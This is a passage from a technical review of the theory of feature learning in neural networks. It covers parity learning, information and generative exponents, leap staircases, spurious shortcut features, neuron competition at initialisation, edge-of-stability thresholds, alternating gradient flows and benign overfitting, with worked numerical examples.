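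For ordinary networks, Barak and colleagues tracked the largest change in any single weight since the start of training. This hidden progress measure rose while the loss was flat, and it behaved differently when they trained on pure noise. Someone inspecting the weights could have identified the hidden bits before the loss fell.

### Width as parallel luck

These experiments used fresh data for every batch, and widening the network soon stopped reducing the training time. Width matters more when data are scarce. In *Pareto Frontiers in Neural Feature Learning*, Edelman, Goel and colleagues (2023) studied parities with a small, fixed training set. They prove that, roughly, the number of parameters times the number of steps times the number of examples must be at least half the number of possible sets times the desired probability of success. A bigger network, longer training or more attempts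 can therefore make up for a shortage of examples.

Edelman and colleagues construct networks in which width substitutes for data. Suppose each neuron starts with nonzero weights on only s of the n input bits, chosen at random. The probability that these include all k hidden bits is about (s/n)ᵏ. For n = 100, k = 3 and s = 20, the exact probability is about 1 in 140, so a network with 1,000 neurons should contain about seven such neurons. Each has to detect a parity among 20 bits instead of 100, which takes far fewer examples. Edelman and colleagues compare these neurons to winning lottery tickets. Which neurons come to carry the feature depends on their random starting weights rather than on the data.

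In 50 trials for each pairing of width and data set size, wider networks succeeded with fewer examples. Some runs fitted the training data long before the error on new data dropped, a delay known as grokking. Further experiments checked whether the findings carried over to real data, using 16 classification tasks on tables, where the answer may depend on a few columns. Greater width and sparse starting weights improved the results, and the networks sometimes beat tuned random forests, a strong method for such data.

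### The information exponent

For Gaussian inputs, the information exponent measures how well hidden a direction is. Suppose the label depends only on z, the input's component along an unknown unit vector w*. Any reasonable function of z is a constant plus a weighted sum of the Hermite polynomials z, z² − 1, z³ − 3z and so on (up to scaling), which are uncorrelated with each other when z is Gaussian. The information exponent is the degree of the first of these polynomials that correlates with the label. For y = z³ − 3z it is 3, because the label has no correlation with z or z² − 1.

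The information exponent k matters because a neuron's weight vector starts nearly orthogonal to w*. Their overlap m is initially about 1/√d, and the average gradient increases it at a rate proportional to m^(k−1). For k = 1 this rate doesn't depend on m, but for k = 3 it is only about 1/d at the start. Compared with k = 2, a larger k slows the growth by a factor of about d^((k−2)/2), and noise forces the steps to be smaller by the same factor, so training needs about d^(k−2) times as many examples.

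*Online stochastic gradient descent on non-convex losses from high-dimensional inference* (Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath, 2020) introduced the exponent and proved the resulting thresholds for online gradient descent, which uses each example once. Online gradient descent needs about d examples for k = 1, d log d for k = 2 and d^(k−1) for k ≥ 3, up to logarithmic factors. Once the overlap is substantial, the rest of training takes only about d more examples. With d = 1,000 and k = 3, the search takes about a million examples and the rest of training about a thousand. The long plateau and sudden drop in parity learning have the same cause.

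### Getting more out of each label

These thresholds depend on the algorithm as well as the target. With squared loss, the gradient is the average of (f(x) − y)∇f(x), so the label affects it only through its correlation with some function of the input. *Computational-Statistical Gaps in Gaussian Single-Index Models* (Damian, Pillaud-Vivien and colleagues, 2024) studies what algorithms can learn without that restriction.

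For example, when the target is y = z³ − 3z, the label exceeds 2 exactly when z exceeds 2, which happens in 2.3% of examples. The average value of z in those examples is about 2.4, so averaging their inputs gives a vector that points towards w*. Replacing y by "1 if y is above 2, otherwise 0" therefore lowers the information exponent from 3 to 1. The generative exponent, g, is the lowest information exponent that any transformation of the label can achieve. Damian and colleagues show that about d^max(1, g/2) examples are enough for an efficient algorithm, and they give evidence that no efficient noise-tolerant algorithm can succeed with fewer.

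For d = 1,000, ignoring constants, the counts are as follows.

| Target | Information exponent | Online gradient descent | Generative exponent | With transformed labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| z | 1 | 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 |
| z² − 1 | 2 | 7,000 | 2 | 1,000 |
| z³ − 3z | 3 | 1 million | 1 | 1,000 |
| z⁴ − 6z² + 3 | 4 | 1 billion | 2 | 1,000 |
| z² e^(−z²) | 4 | 1 billion | 4 | 1 million |

Every polynomial has a generative exponent of 1 or 2, so much of the apparent difficulty comes from squared loss and fresh data. A loss whose gradient contains a nonlinear function of the label removes part of this difficulty, and using the same examples twice can too, even with squared loss. After one step on an example, the neuron's weights contain a small multiple of yx. On the second pass, the neuron's inner product with that example has shifted by an amount that depends on y, so the second update contains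 y multiplied by another function of y. *The Benefits of Reusing Batches for Gradient Descent in Two-Layer Networks* (2024) shows that two passes over one batch are enough to find the target's directions in a much wider class of problems than fresh batches allow, although some symmetric functions remain hard.

Transforming the labels doesn't help with parity. Since y is always +1 or −1, any function of y has the form a + by, and its correlations are just b times the old ones (apart from the constant). Reusing data can still reduce the number of distinct examples needed, and Barak and colleagues trained networks on parities with far fewer than nᵏ examples, but learning parities still takes a lot of computation.

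*A Noise Sensitivity Exponent Controls Large Statistical-to-Computational Gaps* (2026) finds that high noise also opens large gaps between what the data contain and what efficient algorithms can extract, even for targets that count as easy by their generative exponent. For targets with several directions, the same obstacle affects telling the directions apart, which is a separate step from finding the space they span. A neuron can match an individual feature only if training does both.

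### Staircases

A target with several terms can be much easier to learn than its hardest term alone. For example, x₁x₂x₃ and x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ depend on the same three coordinates, where the inputs are again random signs. *The merged-staircase property* shows that any linear method on fixed features needs on the order of d³ examples to learn either target. A two-layer network trained on fresh batches can learn the second, but not the first, with about d examples. As in the two-term staircase of Dandi and colleagues, each coordinate the network learns makes the next one detectable.

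Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, measure this with a quantity called the leap. Suppose the target is a sum of products of coordinates. For each ordering of the products, take the largest number of new coordinates that any one product introduces. The leap is the smallest such number over all orderings. It is 1 for the staircase above and 3 for x₁x₂x₃. For x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₃x₄ it is 2, because x₃x₄ introduces two new coordinates in any ordering. For Gaussian inputs, Hermite polynomials replace the products, and each new coordinate counts as many times as the degree of its polynomial. The leap of a single Hermite polynomial therefore equals its information exponent.

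Abbe and colleagues conjecture that online gradient descent needs about d^max(leap−1, 1) steps for almost all choices of the target's coefficients. In 1,000 dimensions, learning x₁x₂x₃x₄ would take about a billion steps. Adding the term x₁x₂ to the target reduces the leap from 4 to 2 and the estimate to about a thousand steps. Abbe and colleagues prove a version of the conjecture for a class of Gaussian targets, training the two layers separately and making some technical changes to the algorithm.

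To illustrate the sequence, they trained a network of 300 neurons on 100-dimensional inputs with a target of four terms, the products of the first 1, 5, 9 and 14 coordinates. The error fell in drops with plateaus between them, and with each drop the network learned one more term. The proof covers this step-by-step pattern only when the leaps get larger as training proceeds.

### A shortcut that blocks the real rule

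Learning an easy part first helps on a staircase because x₁ is also a factor in the harder term. Learning an easy feature that isn't part of the harder one can hinder learning. LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, take the label y = −x₁x₂, which is the exclusive-or (XOR) of two bits, and make a third bit agree with the label in a fraction 1 − λ of the examples. The third bit is a spurious feature, meaning that it predicts the label in the training data but has no part in the true rule. A familiar example is the background of an image, when a classifier relies on it to identify the object.

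The analysis covers a two-layer ReLU network with both layers trained together on fresh batches, using the logistic loss. At first, the weight on x₃ and the XOR component of each neuron both tend to grow exponentially, but x₃ has a head start of a factor of about √d because it correlates directly with the label. Soon the network predicts from x₃ alone. Its predictions are correct by a widening margin on the majority of examples, so the logistic loss gives those examples less and less weight, and the gradient that would have grown the XOR component dies away.

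The theorem applies when λ is much smaller than 1/log d, so that exceptions to the shortcut are very rare. By the end of training, accuracy approaches 100% where x₃ agrees with the label and 0% where it doesn't. This happens even with data that would be enough to learn XOR if the shortcut were absent. The result concerns a training run of a particular length and doesn't rule out later learning.

When exceptions are more common, the network continues to get them badly wrong, so they still contribute strongly to the gradient. In a simplified model of one neuron, where λ is the fraction of examples that are exceptions, the shortcut stops growing once the margin reaches log((1 − λ)/λ). The XOR component then grows at a rate of 2λ(1 − λ) log((1 − λ)/λ), which is about 0.40 for λ = 0.1 and 0.014 for λ = 0.001. Making exceptions 100 times rarer therefore slows the growth by a factor of about 29.

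LaBonte and Muthukumar also simulated ten neurons in 100 dimensions. When λ was large enough, several neurons picked up the XOR signal around step 500. The network split into one group of neurons for the signal and another for the shortcut, and it never fully discarded the shortcut. A neuron in the shortcut group responds to one identifiable property of the input, so it could be mistaken for one that detects a clean, meaningful feature, even though that property is irrelevant to the true rule. Some methods for removing shortcuts refit only the output weights, on the assumption that the hidden layer has learned both features, but this assumption is false under the conditions of the theorem.

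### Whether every circuit has a learnable history

If networks can acquire complicated structure only in small steps, their finished structure might be easier to understand. Vaintrob (2025), in *the subset parity learning problem much more than you wanted*, sets out the theoretical basis for this idea. The post considers learning the parity of an arbitrary subset of n bits. No gradient-based algorithm can do this in polynomial time, even though a network of modest size can compute any such parity and standard linear algebra finds the subset from about 2n examples. Vaintrob explains that no simpler function gives a partly correct answer that training could build on. A learnable algorithm must therefore combine simpler pieces that training can find without exponential luck, each of which reduces the loss.

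A commenter on the post concluded that each circuit (a part of the network that carries out one computation) is the endpoint of a "training story", in which each stage is a simple change that adds some complexity. A researcher could then interpret the circuit one stage at a time, which would be harder if networks learned large chunks of structure all at once. Vaintrob agreed, citing evidence from toy models and language models, and pointed to the work on leap complexity as a case where the idea is already mathematically precise.

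The leap also indicates how big the chunks can be. If the conjecture of Abbe and colleagues holds, a billion steps in 1,000 dimensions are enough to join four new coordinates at once, but not five. Chunks of that size are small enough to study by hand, though the estimate assumes fresh data and unstructured inputs. The small parities that Barak and colleagues trained are chunks in this sense because the weights changed gradually, but no intermediate stage was useful for predicting the label. We would have to explain such a circuit's training by how its weights grew, since there was no sequence of simpler working algorithms.

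The comments also raised doubts about how far the argument extends. One reader found parity somewhat pathological and had no good estimate of how often real training data contain similar problems. Vaintrob called this an important crux and was unsure of the answer. Much of human thinking seems to run in parallel, but the brain may also carry out long sequential computations that yield no partial results, and a model that imitates them would have to learn something like parity. Vaintrob also doubted that the proof would generalise easily, because it relies on different parities being exactly uncorrelated, and few realistic families of algorithms have this property.

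Another reader suggested that a language model trained on a mixture of web text and parity problems might learn parity after all, using abilities it learned from the text. The circuit would still have a history, but that history would include unrelated tasks, so we could not reconstruct it from the parity problem alone.

Even a complete history wouldn't guarantee that the pieces mean anything. An earlier post, *The Low-Hanging Fruit Prior and sloped valleys in the loss landscape*, conjectures that a network repeatedly adds the easiest circuit to learn that still provides usable information. In its digit-recognition example, some circuits detect the shapes of digits and others memorise patterns.

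## How features compete for a neuron during training

A network can find the right directions without giving any neuron to a single feature. In the worked example of sparse coding, the first gradient step moves every neuron towards roughly the same weighted sum of all 10,000 feature directions. For one feature to dominate a neuron, training has to widen the small differences between the neuron's random starting overlaps. (A neuron's overlap with a feature, written a below, is the inner product of its weight vector with the feature direction.)

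Whether the differences widen depends on how fast an overlap grows at each size. Suppose a neuron's overlaps with two features start at 0.011 and 0.010. The table shows the smaller overlap when the larger one reaches 1.1.

| Growth rate of an overlap a | Larger overlap | Smaller overlap | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 1.1 | 1.099 | 1.001 |
| Proportional to a | 1.1 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| Proportional to a² | 1.1 | 0.1 | 11 |
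| Constant above 0.0105, zero below | 1.1 | 0.010 | 110 |

In the third row, da/dt = a², so a(t) = a₀/(1 − a₀t), where a₀ is the starting value. This becomes infinite at time 1/a₀, which is about 91 for the larger overlap and 100 for the smaller. At time 90, the overlaps are 1.1 and 0.1. In a network, growth in the larger overlap reduces the errors that make both overlaps grow, so the smaller one may never catch up.

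This law holds, for example, for a neuron that cubes its inner product. The slope of u³ is 3u², so when a feature dominates the inner product, each occurrence changes the weights along that feature by an amount proportional to a². If the features also differ in usefulness, so that da/dt = c·a² with a different c for each, the feature with the largest c·a₀ wins, where a₀ is the starting value of a. A 10% larger a₀ therefore helps a feature exactly as much as a 10% larger c.

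A ReLU has a slope of 0 or 1, so when the neuron fires, the size of the change doesn't depend on the overlap. With zero bias, a weak feature hardly affects when the neuron fires, so all overlaps grow at a nearly constant rate, as in the first row. The initial differences then become negligible. With a high threshold, the growth can resemble the last row instead.

### Lucky neurons

Allen-Zhu and Li prove that a threshold can give every feature its own neuron. Because the feature directions are orthogonal, a neuron's starting overlaps with the d features are independent Gaussians with standard deviation σ₀. The largest is typically about σ₀√(2 log d).

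A neuron is "potentially lucky" for a feature if its squared overlap with that feature is above 2.01 σ₀² log d, slightly more than chance usually produces. It is "surely lucky" if the squared overlap is above 2.02 σ₀² log d, its squared overlap with every other feature is below the lower threshold, and the overlap has the sign that helps predict the label. For d = 10,000, the thresholds correspond to overlaps of 4.30σ₀ and 4.31σ₀. The neuron's bias starts between them.

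At first, only unusually strong occurrences of a feature matter. The data model requires each feature to appear at full strength, +1 or −1, in at least a fraction of order 1/d of the inputs. In a surely lucky neuron, a full-strength occurrence with the right sign lifts the inner product over the threshold. On those inputs, the label agrees with the feature more often than not, so the overlap grows at a steady rate of order 1/d. An ordinary occurrence, with strength 0.19 in the worked example, shifts the inner product by only about 0.8σ₀ and has little effect.

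A feature whose overlap is below the threshold can't make the neuron fire by itself, even at full strength. The neuron then fires almost independently of that feature, and only on a few inputs, so the overlap barely grows.

Meanwhile the bias rises at a constant rate. In the proof, this rate is set so that a surely lucky overlap grows at least 20 times as fast as the bias, which keeps it above the threshold while the other overlaps fall further below. By the end of this first phase, ignoring constants and logarithms, the winning overlap has grown by a factor of d/k, or about 360 in the worked example, and the others are still near their starting size. The winning overlap now outweighs the other 9,999 combined, because their total length is only about 100σ₀. All the weights are still so small that the network's accuracy is about 50%.

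In the second phase, the loss falls. The bias rises to a fixed level, while the winning overlap grows to at least 2√k times the bias. An occurrence of strength 1/√k then reaches at least twice the threshold, so the neuron detects ordinary occurrences too.

The theorem holds for networks with only slightly more neurons than features. With d features and about d^1.01 neurons, every feature has at least one surely lucky neuron and at most about d^0.01 potentially lucky ones. After training, each neuron has large components along at most a constant number of features. At least on the order of d neurons have a large component along exactly one feature, plus a small mixture of all the others. Which features a neuron can learn depends only on its random starting weights.

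The threshold separates the winning overlap from the others, so the winning overlap grows steadily and the others hardly move, as in the last row of the table. None of the overlaps grows in proportion to a².

The proof applies in the limit of very large d, and the worked example is far from it. The gap between the two thresholds is about 0.01σ₀, but the other features and the noise shift the neuron's inner product by about 1.4σ₀, more than a hundred times as much. At d = 10,000, a network with d^1.01 neurons has about 11,000, and only about 7% of the features would have a surely lucky neuron. Covering every feature would probably take about 1.5 million neurons. These counts mean that the theorem gives no guarantee for a network of this size, but they don't predict how a real one would behave, because the exact thresholds are there to simplify the proof.

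### What the proof sets by hand

The fixed output weights and hand-set biases both affect this competition. Because its output weight is fixed, a neuron can't change which class it supports or gain influence by increasing that weight. All neurons share one bias, and Allen-Zhu and Li choose its starting value, growth rate and final level. They also add random noise to each neuron's inner product to smooth the transition between firing and not firing, and they reduce this noise relative to the bias as training proceeds.

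The bias schedule matters most because the threshold is what makes neurons selective in the theorem. Gradient descent would raise the bias by itself only if the noise contained enough large spikes along the feature directions, and Allen-Zhu and Li omit the proof for that case. They also illustrate the lottery with AlexNet trained on CIFAR-10, but this can't confirm the mechanism in detail. Nobody knows the true feature directions of photographs, so the lucky neurons can't be counted.

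### Learning a threshold with large steps

Ahn, Bubeck and colleagues (2023), in *Learning threshold neurons via the "edge of stability"*, studied how gradient descent could produce a negative bias. They used a very sparse case of the sparse coding model, in which each input contains one feature, with strength +λ or −λ, plus Gaussian noise of standard deviation 1 in every coordinate. The label is the feature's sign. To isolate the bias, they gave the network the correct feature directions and trained only three numbers: a shared bias b and the output weights a⁺ and a⁻, for neurons that detect positive and negative features respectively.

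Ahn and colleagues ran an experiment with 200 dimensions, 300 examples and λ = 3. They kept the number of steps times the step size fixed, so runs with smaller steps took proportionally more of them. The bias hardly moved at step sizes of 0.000025 and 0.00025. At 0.0025 it fell noticeably, while the loss went up and down and the sum a⁺ + a⁻ oscillated wildly. Test accuracy rose with the step size.

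They explain this with a simplified model of early training. With a bias near zero, most of the network's output comes from noise in the 200 coordinates, which adds up to nearly the same number, A·g(b), on every input. Here A = d(a⁺ + a⁻), and g(b) is the average of ReLU(u + b) for a standard Gaussian u. A constant output is useless when the two classes are equally common, so gradient descent removes it, either by bringing A to zero or by lowering b, which makes g(b) smaller.

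The model's effective step size for A is 2d² times larger than for b, so with small steps A reaches zero before b has moved by more than about 1/d². Training then has no further reason to lower the bias at this stage. With larger steps, A overshoots. Near zero, each step gives approximately

A_new = (1 − ηd²g(b)²/2) · A.

If ηd²g(b)²/2 exceeds 2, A changes sign and grows in size at every step. These swings lower b, whatever A's sign, and stop only when g(b) is small enough. Since g(0)² = 1/(2π), the swings start at b = 0 only if η is above 8π/d², which is about 0.0006 for d = 200. This threshold matches the sharp transition in the experiment.

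At η = 10π/d² the model predicts a final bias below −0.087. By the same formula, a step size of 0.0025 in 200 dimensions should bring it to about −0.5 or lower. (Half the feature strength would be a threshold of 1.5.)

The overshooting is an example of the edge of stability, in which the loss surface's greatest curvature hovers around 2/η, the highest value at which gradient descent is stable. Researchers often study training in the limit of infinitely small steps, called gradient flow. Gradient flow never learns a useful threshold in this model, so an analysis based on it would miss the effect.

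Ahn and colleagues also saw unsteady loss and falling biases together in a two-layer network that had to learn the feature directions as well, and saw something similar in a ResNet-18 trained on two classes of CIFAR-10. They have no theorem for these cases and leave the full sparse coding problem open. Their model therefore explains where a threshold can come from, but it doesn't show that the threshold appears early enough to decide which feature a neuron learns, whereas Allen-Zhu and Li's proof has a threshold in place from the first step.

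### Noise and sparse activity

*SGD with Large Step Sizes Learns Sparse Features* (Andriushchenko, Varre and colleagues, 2023) proposes a different way for neurons to become selective, which depends on random noise in the gradient. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) computes each step from one example or a small batch, so its steps vary randomly around the full gradient. This noise shrinks as the training loss approaches zero, but large steps can keep the loss at a plateau for a long time, during which the noise continues to act on the weights.

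The noise is multiplicative, so its size depends on the weights, and multiplicative noise tends to shrink the values it acts on. For example, if a number repeatedly rises or falls by 50% with equal probability, one rise and one fall multiply it by 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. In a ReLU network, a neuron's weights receive no gradient, and therefore no noise, from examples on which it does not fire. Andriushchenko and colleagues conjecture that the noise makes each neuron fire on fewer examples, except where the neuron is needed to fit the data.

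The theory behind this is best established for diagonal linear networks, in which each input coordinate has its own pair of weights uᵢ and vᵢ and the output is the sum of uᵢvᵢxᵢ. Earlier work on a closely related process showed that the noise drives the products uᵢvᵢ to zero for unneeded coordinates. Andriushchenko and colleagues trained such networks on 80 examples with 200 coordinates, of which 20 mattered. The longer they kept the step size large before reducing it, the sparser the solution and the lower the test error. Full-batch gradient descent with large steps did not generally find the sparsest solution, so large steps alone are not enough in this setting. The bias mechanism of Ahn and colleagues, however, does not require noise.

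They also trained deep networks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 classes) and Tiny ImageNet, and measured the average fraction of a layer's neurons that were active on an input, counting neurons with nearly identical responses as one. In the last block of a DenseNet-100, an image classifier, this fraction was typically 50–60% after training with small steps and 10–20% with large ones. In the basic CIFAR-100 experiment, test error was about 60% with small steps and 35% with large ones.

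These differences are large, but their cause is uncertain. Andriushchenko and colleagues don't claim that sparser activity causes the lower error on these datasets. They also found that in some deep networks the early and middle layers stayed close to their random starting weights when the steps were small, so the comparison may partly be between lazy training and feature learning of any kind. The measure is also limited as a guide to interpreting neurons, because it can fall either when neurons fire on fewer inputs or when more of them become duplicates. Even a neuron that fires on only 10% of images may still respond to several unrelated things in them.

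### Dormant and active neurons

Neurons also compete with each other, because once one neuron has learned a feature, the remaining errors contain less of it. *Alternating Gradient Flows* (Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues, 2025) combines this with the competition between features within a neuron in an approximation of training. The approximation is for two-layer networks trained with squared loss, very small starting weights and infinitely small steps.

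Their approximation, AGF, divides the neurons into active ones, which affect the output, and dormant ones, whose weights are still too small to matter. All neurons start dormant. Let r(x) be the residual, the difference between the target and the output of the active neurons. The utility of a dormant neuron i is

U = average over inputs of fᵢ(x) · r(x),

where fᵢ(x) is its contribution to the output, calculated as if its weights had total length one. The utility is high if the neuron's output would reduce the current error. AGF then alternates between two stages:

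1. Each dormant neuron independently turns towards a direction of higher utility while its weights slowly grow. This stage ends when the first one reaches length one and becomes active.
2. All active neurons adjust together until the loss stops falling. This changes the residual, and so the utilities of the neurons that are still dormant.

The loss plateaus in the first stage and drops suddenly in the second. An active neuron can become dormant again if its weights return to nearly zero.

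The length n of a dormant neuron's combined input and output weights grows at a rate proportional to U·n^(κ−1), where κ is the order of the utility in those weights. This order is 2 for a linear neuron with a trained output weight and for a ReLU neuron without a bias, and 3 for a neuron that squares its inner product. The values 2 and 3 give the second and third growth laws in the table, applied to the length of a whole neuron.

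Starting length matters more when κ = 3 than when κ = 2. Take two neurons with equal, constant utilities and starting lengths of 0.0011 and 0.0010. With κ = 2, the longer one becomes active only 1.4% sooner than the other would have on its own, and by then the other has reached 0.91 and is about to become active too. With κ = 3, the longer one becomes active 9% sooner, when the other has reached only 0.011. A 10% higher utility brings activation forward by 9% in both cases. As starting weights shrink, a head start in length matters less and less for κ = 2, and the utilities determine the order of activation.

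Kunin and colleagues tested AGF in four settings. For diagonal linear networks, they proved that it converges to the behaviour of gradient flow as the starting weights shrink to zero, but there is still no general proof. Features don't compete for neurons in diagonal linear networks, because each coordinate has its own neuron.

In fully connected linear networks, AGF predicts that the network learns one direction at a time, starting with the strongest pattern of correlation between inputs and outputs. Simulations matched this prediction well, but the approximation had to stop tracking individual neurons, because one can mix the hidden neurons of a linear network and undo the mixing in the output weights without changing the function. A single neuron may therefore contain a mixture of features even though the network learns them one after another.

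The third setting was a simplified transformer without nonlinear activations, trained to do linear regression from examples in its input. Its attention heads, the parts that combine information from different positions, behave like neurons with κ = 3. They learn the directions in which the inputs vary most, in decreasing order of variance.

The last test was modular addition, in which the network adds two numbers and keeps the remainder after division by p. Kunin and colleagues used p = 20 and represented each number by a cyclic shift of one fixed pattern, made of three waves with amplitudes 10, 5 and 2.5. A network of 18 neurons that square their inner products learned the waves from largest to smallest. The predicted wait for a wave is inversely proportional to the cube of its amplitude, so halving the amplitude makes the wait eight times longer if the dormant neurons are equally large.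 The trained neurons formed one group for each frequency, with different phases within each group. The analysis shows that six neurons are enough to learn a frequency as well as possible, so here a group of neurons represents each feature, even though each neuron has only one frequency.

Kunin and colleagues' formula for the utility seems to imply that a neuron that starts very close to a weaker frequency will stay there, although few random neurons will start that close. That would contradict their statement that the utility has no local maxima other than the neurons tuned to the strongest frequency, which would mean that almost every neuron first turns towards that frequency, wherever it started. Take a neuron tuned purely to the wave of amplitude 5. Moving 1% of its squared length to the wave of amplitude 10 lowers its utility by about 0.7%, because the loss grows with the square of the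 change and the gain with the cube, so the loss is larger when the change is small. Moving 4% raises the utility slightly.

### Starting luck against later growth

*It's not a Lottery, it's a Race* (Pinson, 2026) tries to explain why a few neurons end up with much larger weights than the rest. The word "lottery" in the title comes from the lottery ticket hypothesis, which says that a large untrained network contains a much smaller one that would do nearly as well if trained alone from the same starting weights. Researchers find these smaller networks by training the large one and removing the smallest weights.

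Pinson studies two-layer ReLU classifiers and trains all the weights, including the biases. At any moment, each neuron has a target direction, given by the error-weighted average that a gradient step adds to its weights. If δ is the angle between a neuron's weight vector and its target, the product of the lengths of its input and output weights grows roughly like

e^(λ‖γ‖ t cos δ),

where λ is the learning rate and ‖γ‖ the length of the average. Suppose two neurons share a target and have cosines of 0.9 and 0.6. By the time λ‖γ‖t reaches 10, the first has grown about 8,100-fold and the second about 400-fold. The first then does most of the work of reducing the errors, which slows the growth of both, and the second never catches up.

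Neurons start growing before they finish turning. In Kunin and colleagues' equations, too, a small neuron's direction changes much faster than its length in absolute terms, but the proportional change in its length is comparably fast. A well-aligned neuron can therefore gain a large lead while the others are still turning. AGF includes this effect when it adds up each neuron's utility over time, though some of its closed-form estimates assume instant alignment.

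To test the prediction, Pinson trained networks of 250 neurons on greyscale CIFAR-10 images, with aeroplanes and cats as one class and cars and birds as the other. With 200 images and very small starting weights, a neuron's initial angle to its target largely predicted its final size. The angle after 500 steps, before the loss fell, predicted the final size very well. Many neurons had become near-duplicates, and merging them left 150 neurons and raised the loss by only 0.1%. With more typical starting weights, the angles were still informative, but exponential growth was less distinct and merging neurons damaged the network. Exponential growth was even less distinct with 2,000 images.

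The dispute is smaller than the title suggests, because Pinson accepts that the winners have favourable starting weights, which makes the outcome partly a lottery. Pinson differs from Allen-Zhu and Li on how much one could predict before training. In their theorem, the starting weights fix which features a neuron can ever win. Pinson gives several reasons why prediction should be incomplete in ordinary networks: the examples on which a neuron fires change as it turns, groups of neurons learn at different speeds, and targets can move once the loss starts to fall, which gives some neurons a second chance. AGF also allows for this last possibility, because a dormant neuron's utility changes whenever another neuron becomes active.

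How much luck matters also depends on how similar the features are. Allen-Zhu and Li give every feature about the same influence on the label, so only the starting weights can determine which one a neuron learns. The waves in the modular addition experiment differ in amplitude by factors of two, and their amplitudes determine the order in which the network learns them. Most interpretability studies of modular addition represent each number by a vector with a single 1, which contains every frequency at the same amplitude. AGF's ordering rule then doesn't rank the frequencies, so the starting weights should determine which ones the network learns first. Two networks trained on the same data could therefore learn the same features in a different order and in different neurons.

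A neuron that aligns with its target direction hasn't necessarily learned a single feature. Pinson treats such a neuron as monosemantic in this binary setting, but early in training the target is the sum of one class's inputs minus the sum of the other's, over the examples on which the neuron fires. If a neuron fires on both aeroplanes and cats, its target contains both. Whether the target is a single feature depends on how selectively the neuron fires, which in a ReLU network depends on its threshold.

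## Rare features against common features and memorised noise

Features compete for training examples as well as for neurons. As with the shortcut that blocked XOR, examples that the network already classifies confidently contribute little to the gradient. An example with a margin y f(x) of 5 contributes about 75 times less than one with a margin of 0. Suppose a feature occurs in 100 examples, and the network already uses another feature to classify 90 of them with a margin of 5. The gradient along the first feature is then as weak as if it occurred in only 11 examples.

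The network can also fit an example by memorising the random noise in it. This reduces the gradient just as much but doesn't help on new data. So a feature can be easy to detect and still go unlearned, because the network fits the feature's examples using something else first.

### A race between signal and noise

Cao, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Benign Overfitting in Two-layer Convolutional Neural Networks*, analyse a simple version of this race. Each input consists of two patches of d numbers, like two pieces of an image. One patch is the signal yμ, where y is the label and μ is a fixed feature direction. The other is Gaussian noise ξ, perpendicular to μ, with standard deviation σ and therefore a length of about σ√d. The signal-to-noise ratio is

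SNR = ‖μ‖ / (σ√d).

Every neuron processes both patches and adds the results. The output weights are fixed, with half of the neurons supporting each class. The activation function is ReLU(u)^q with q above 2.

For a neuron that supports class +1, the weights are always

w = w₀ + γ μ/‖μ‖² + Σ ρᵢ ξᵢ/‖ξᵢ‖²,

where w₀ is the random start. The coefficient γ measures how much of the signal the neuron has learned, and ρᵢ how far it has memorised the noise of example i.

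Early in training, all examples have about the same weight in the gradient. Let a be the neuron's inner product with the signal and b its inner product with the noise of one example. Ignoring constants, they grow as

da/dt = ‖μ‖² a^(q−1)

db/dt = (1/n)(σ√d)² b^(q−1).

The factor 1/n appears only in the second equation because a large share of the n examples push the neuron towards the signal, while only one pushes it towards that example's noise. But the noise is longer, which raises its growth rate and also gives it a larger starting inner product. If the starting weights have standard deviation σ₀, the signal reaches size one after a time of about 1/(σ₀^(q−2) ‖μ‖^q), and the noise after about n/(σ₀^(q−2) (σ√d)^q). The signal gets there first if

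n · SNR^q > 1.

With q = 3, a ratio of 0.2 requires about 125 examples and a ratio of 0.05 requires about 8,000, ignoring constants and logarithms. At 0.2, the noise is five times as long as the signal, which multiplies the noise's growth rate by 25. Its head start multiplies the rate by another 5, for a total factor of 125.

Cao and colleagues prove that the outcome changes sharply around this threshold. Well above it, some neurons learn the signal, the noise coefficients stay near the scale of the starting values, and the test loss becomes very small. Well below it, the network memorises the noise and hardly learns the signal, so the training loss becomes just as small but the test loss does not. Whichever of the signal and the noise is ahead when the errors start to shrink stays ahead, because the gradient shrinks for both.

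For q = 3, the proof requires d to be at least of order m⁴n⁴, where m is the number of neurons per class. With 125 examples, n⁴ alone is about 240 million, so the counts above illustrate how the threshold scales but don't predict what a practical network needs.

The signal is easy to find even where the network fails. With n = 100 examples, a signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) of 0.05 and d = 100 million dimensions, n is 80 times too small for a network with the cubed activation to learn the signal. But the average of label times input would respond about √(nd) · SNR² = 250 times more strongly to the signal in a new input than to its noise, so a linear classifier using this average would make practically no errors.

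### Plain ReLU learns both

*Benign Overfitting in Two-layer ReLU Convolutional Neural Networks* (Kou, Chen and colleagues, 2023) studies the same network with an ordinary ReLU and a small fraction r of the labels flipped. With this activation, a larger inner product no longer grows faster, so the noise's initial advantage stops mattering. Kou and colleagues prove that γ stays roughly proportional to the sum of the neuron's positive ρᵢ throughout training, with a ratio of about SNR². The network always learns some signal and always memorises noise, which it must do to fit the flipped labels.

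The examples with flipped labels push the neurons towards −μ. Because they are hard to fit, they could receive much larger gradient weights and outweigh the correctly labelled majority. The proof rules this out by showing that the gradient weights of all examples stay within a constant factor of each other, so the majority has the larger total effect.

Test error now depends on whether the signal outweighs the memorised noise on new inputs. The threshold is where n‖μ‖⁴ is about σ⁴d, or equivalently where n · d · SNR⁴ is about 1. The test error is close to r, the lowest possible, well above this threshold and at least r + 0.1 well below it. The simple average of label times input has the same threshold. In 10,000 dimensions with an SNR of 0.05, the threshold is about 16 examples, compared with 8,000 by the formula for the cubed activation.

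The drawback is more memorised noise. The signal part of a neuron's learned weights is at most about √n · SNR times as long as the noise part. With 100 examples in the case above, this limit is one half, and at that limit the signal makes up a fifth of the squared length. It would still shift the neuron's response to a new input about 2.5 times as much as the noise does.

The theorem applies only when n · SNR² is small, so in every network it covers, memorised noise makes up most of what each neuron has learned. A researcher who inspected a neuron's weight vector would see mainly noise, even if the network predicted almost as well as possible.

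The simulations used n = 20 examples in d = 100 dimensions, with a signal of length 5 and about 10% of the labels flipped. The training loss approached zero, and the test error fell to the optimal 10%. The theorem needs d to be much larger than n², which is 400 here, so a model can predict well while memorising noise even without the extreme dimensions in the proof.

### Counting occurrences

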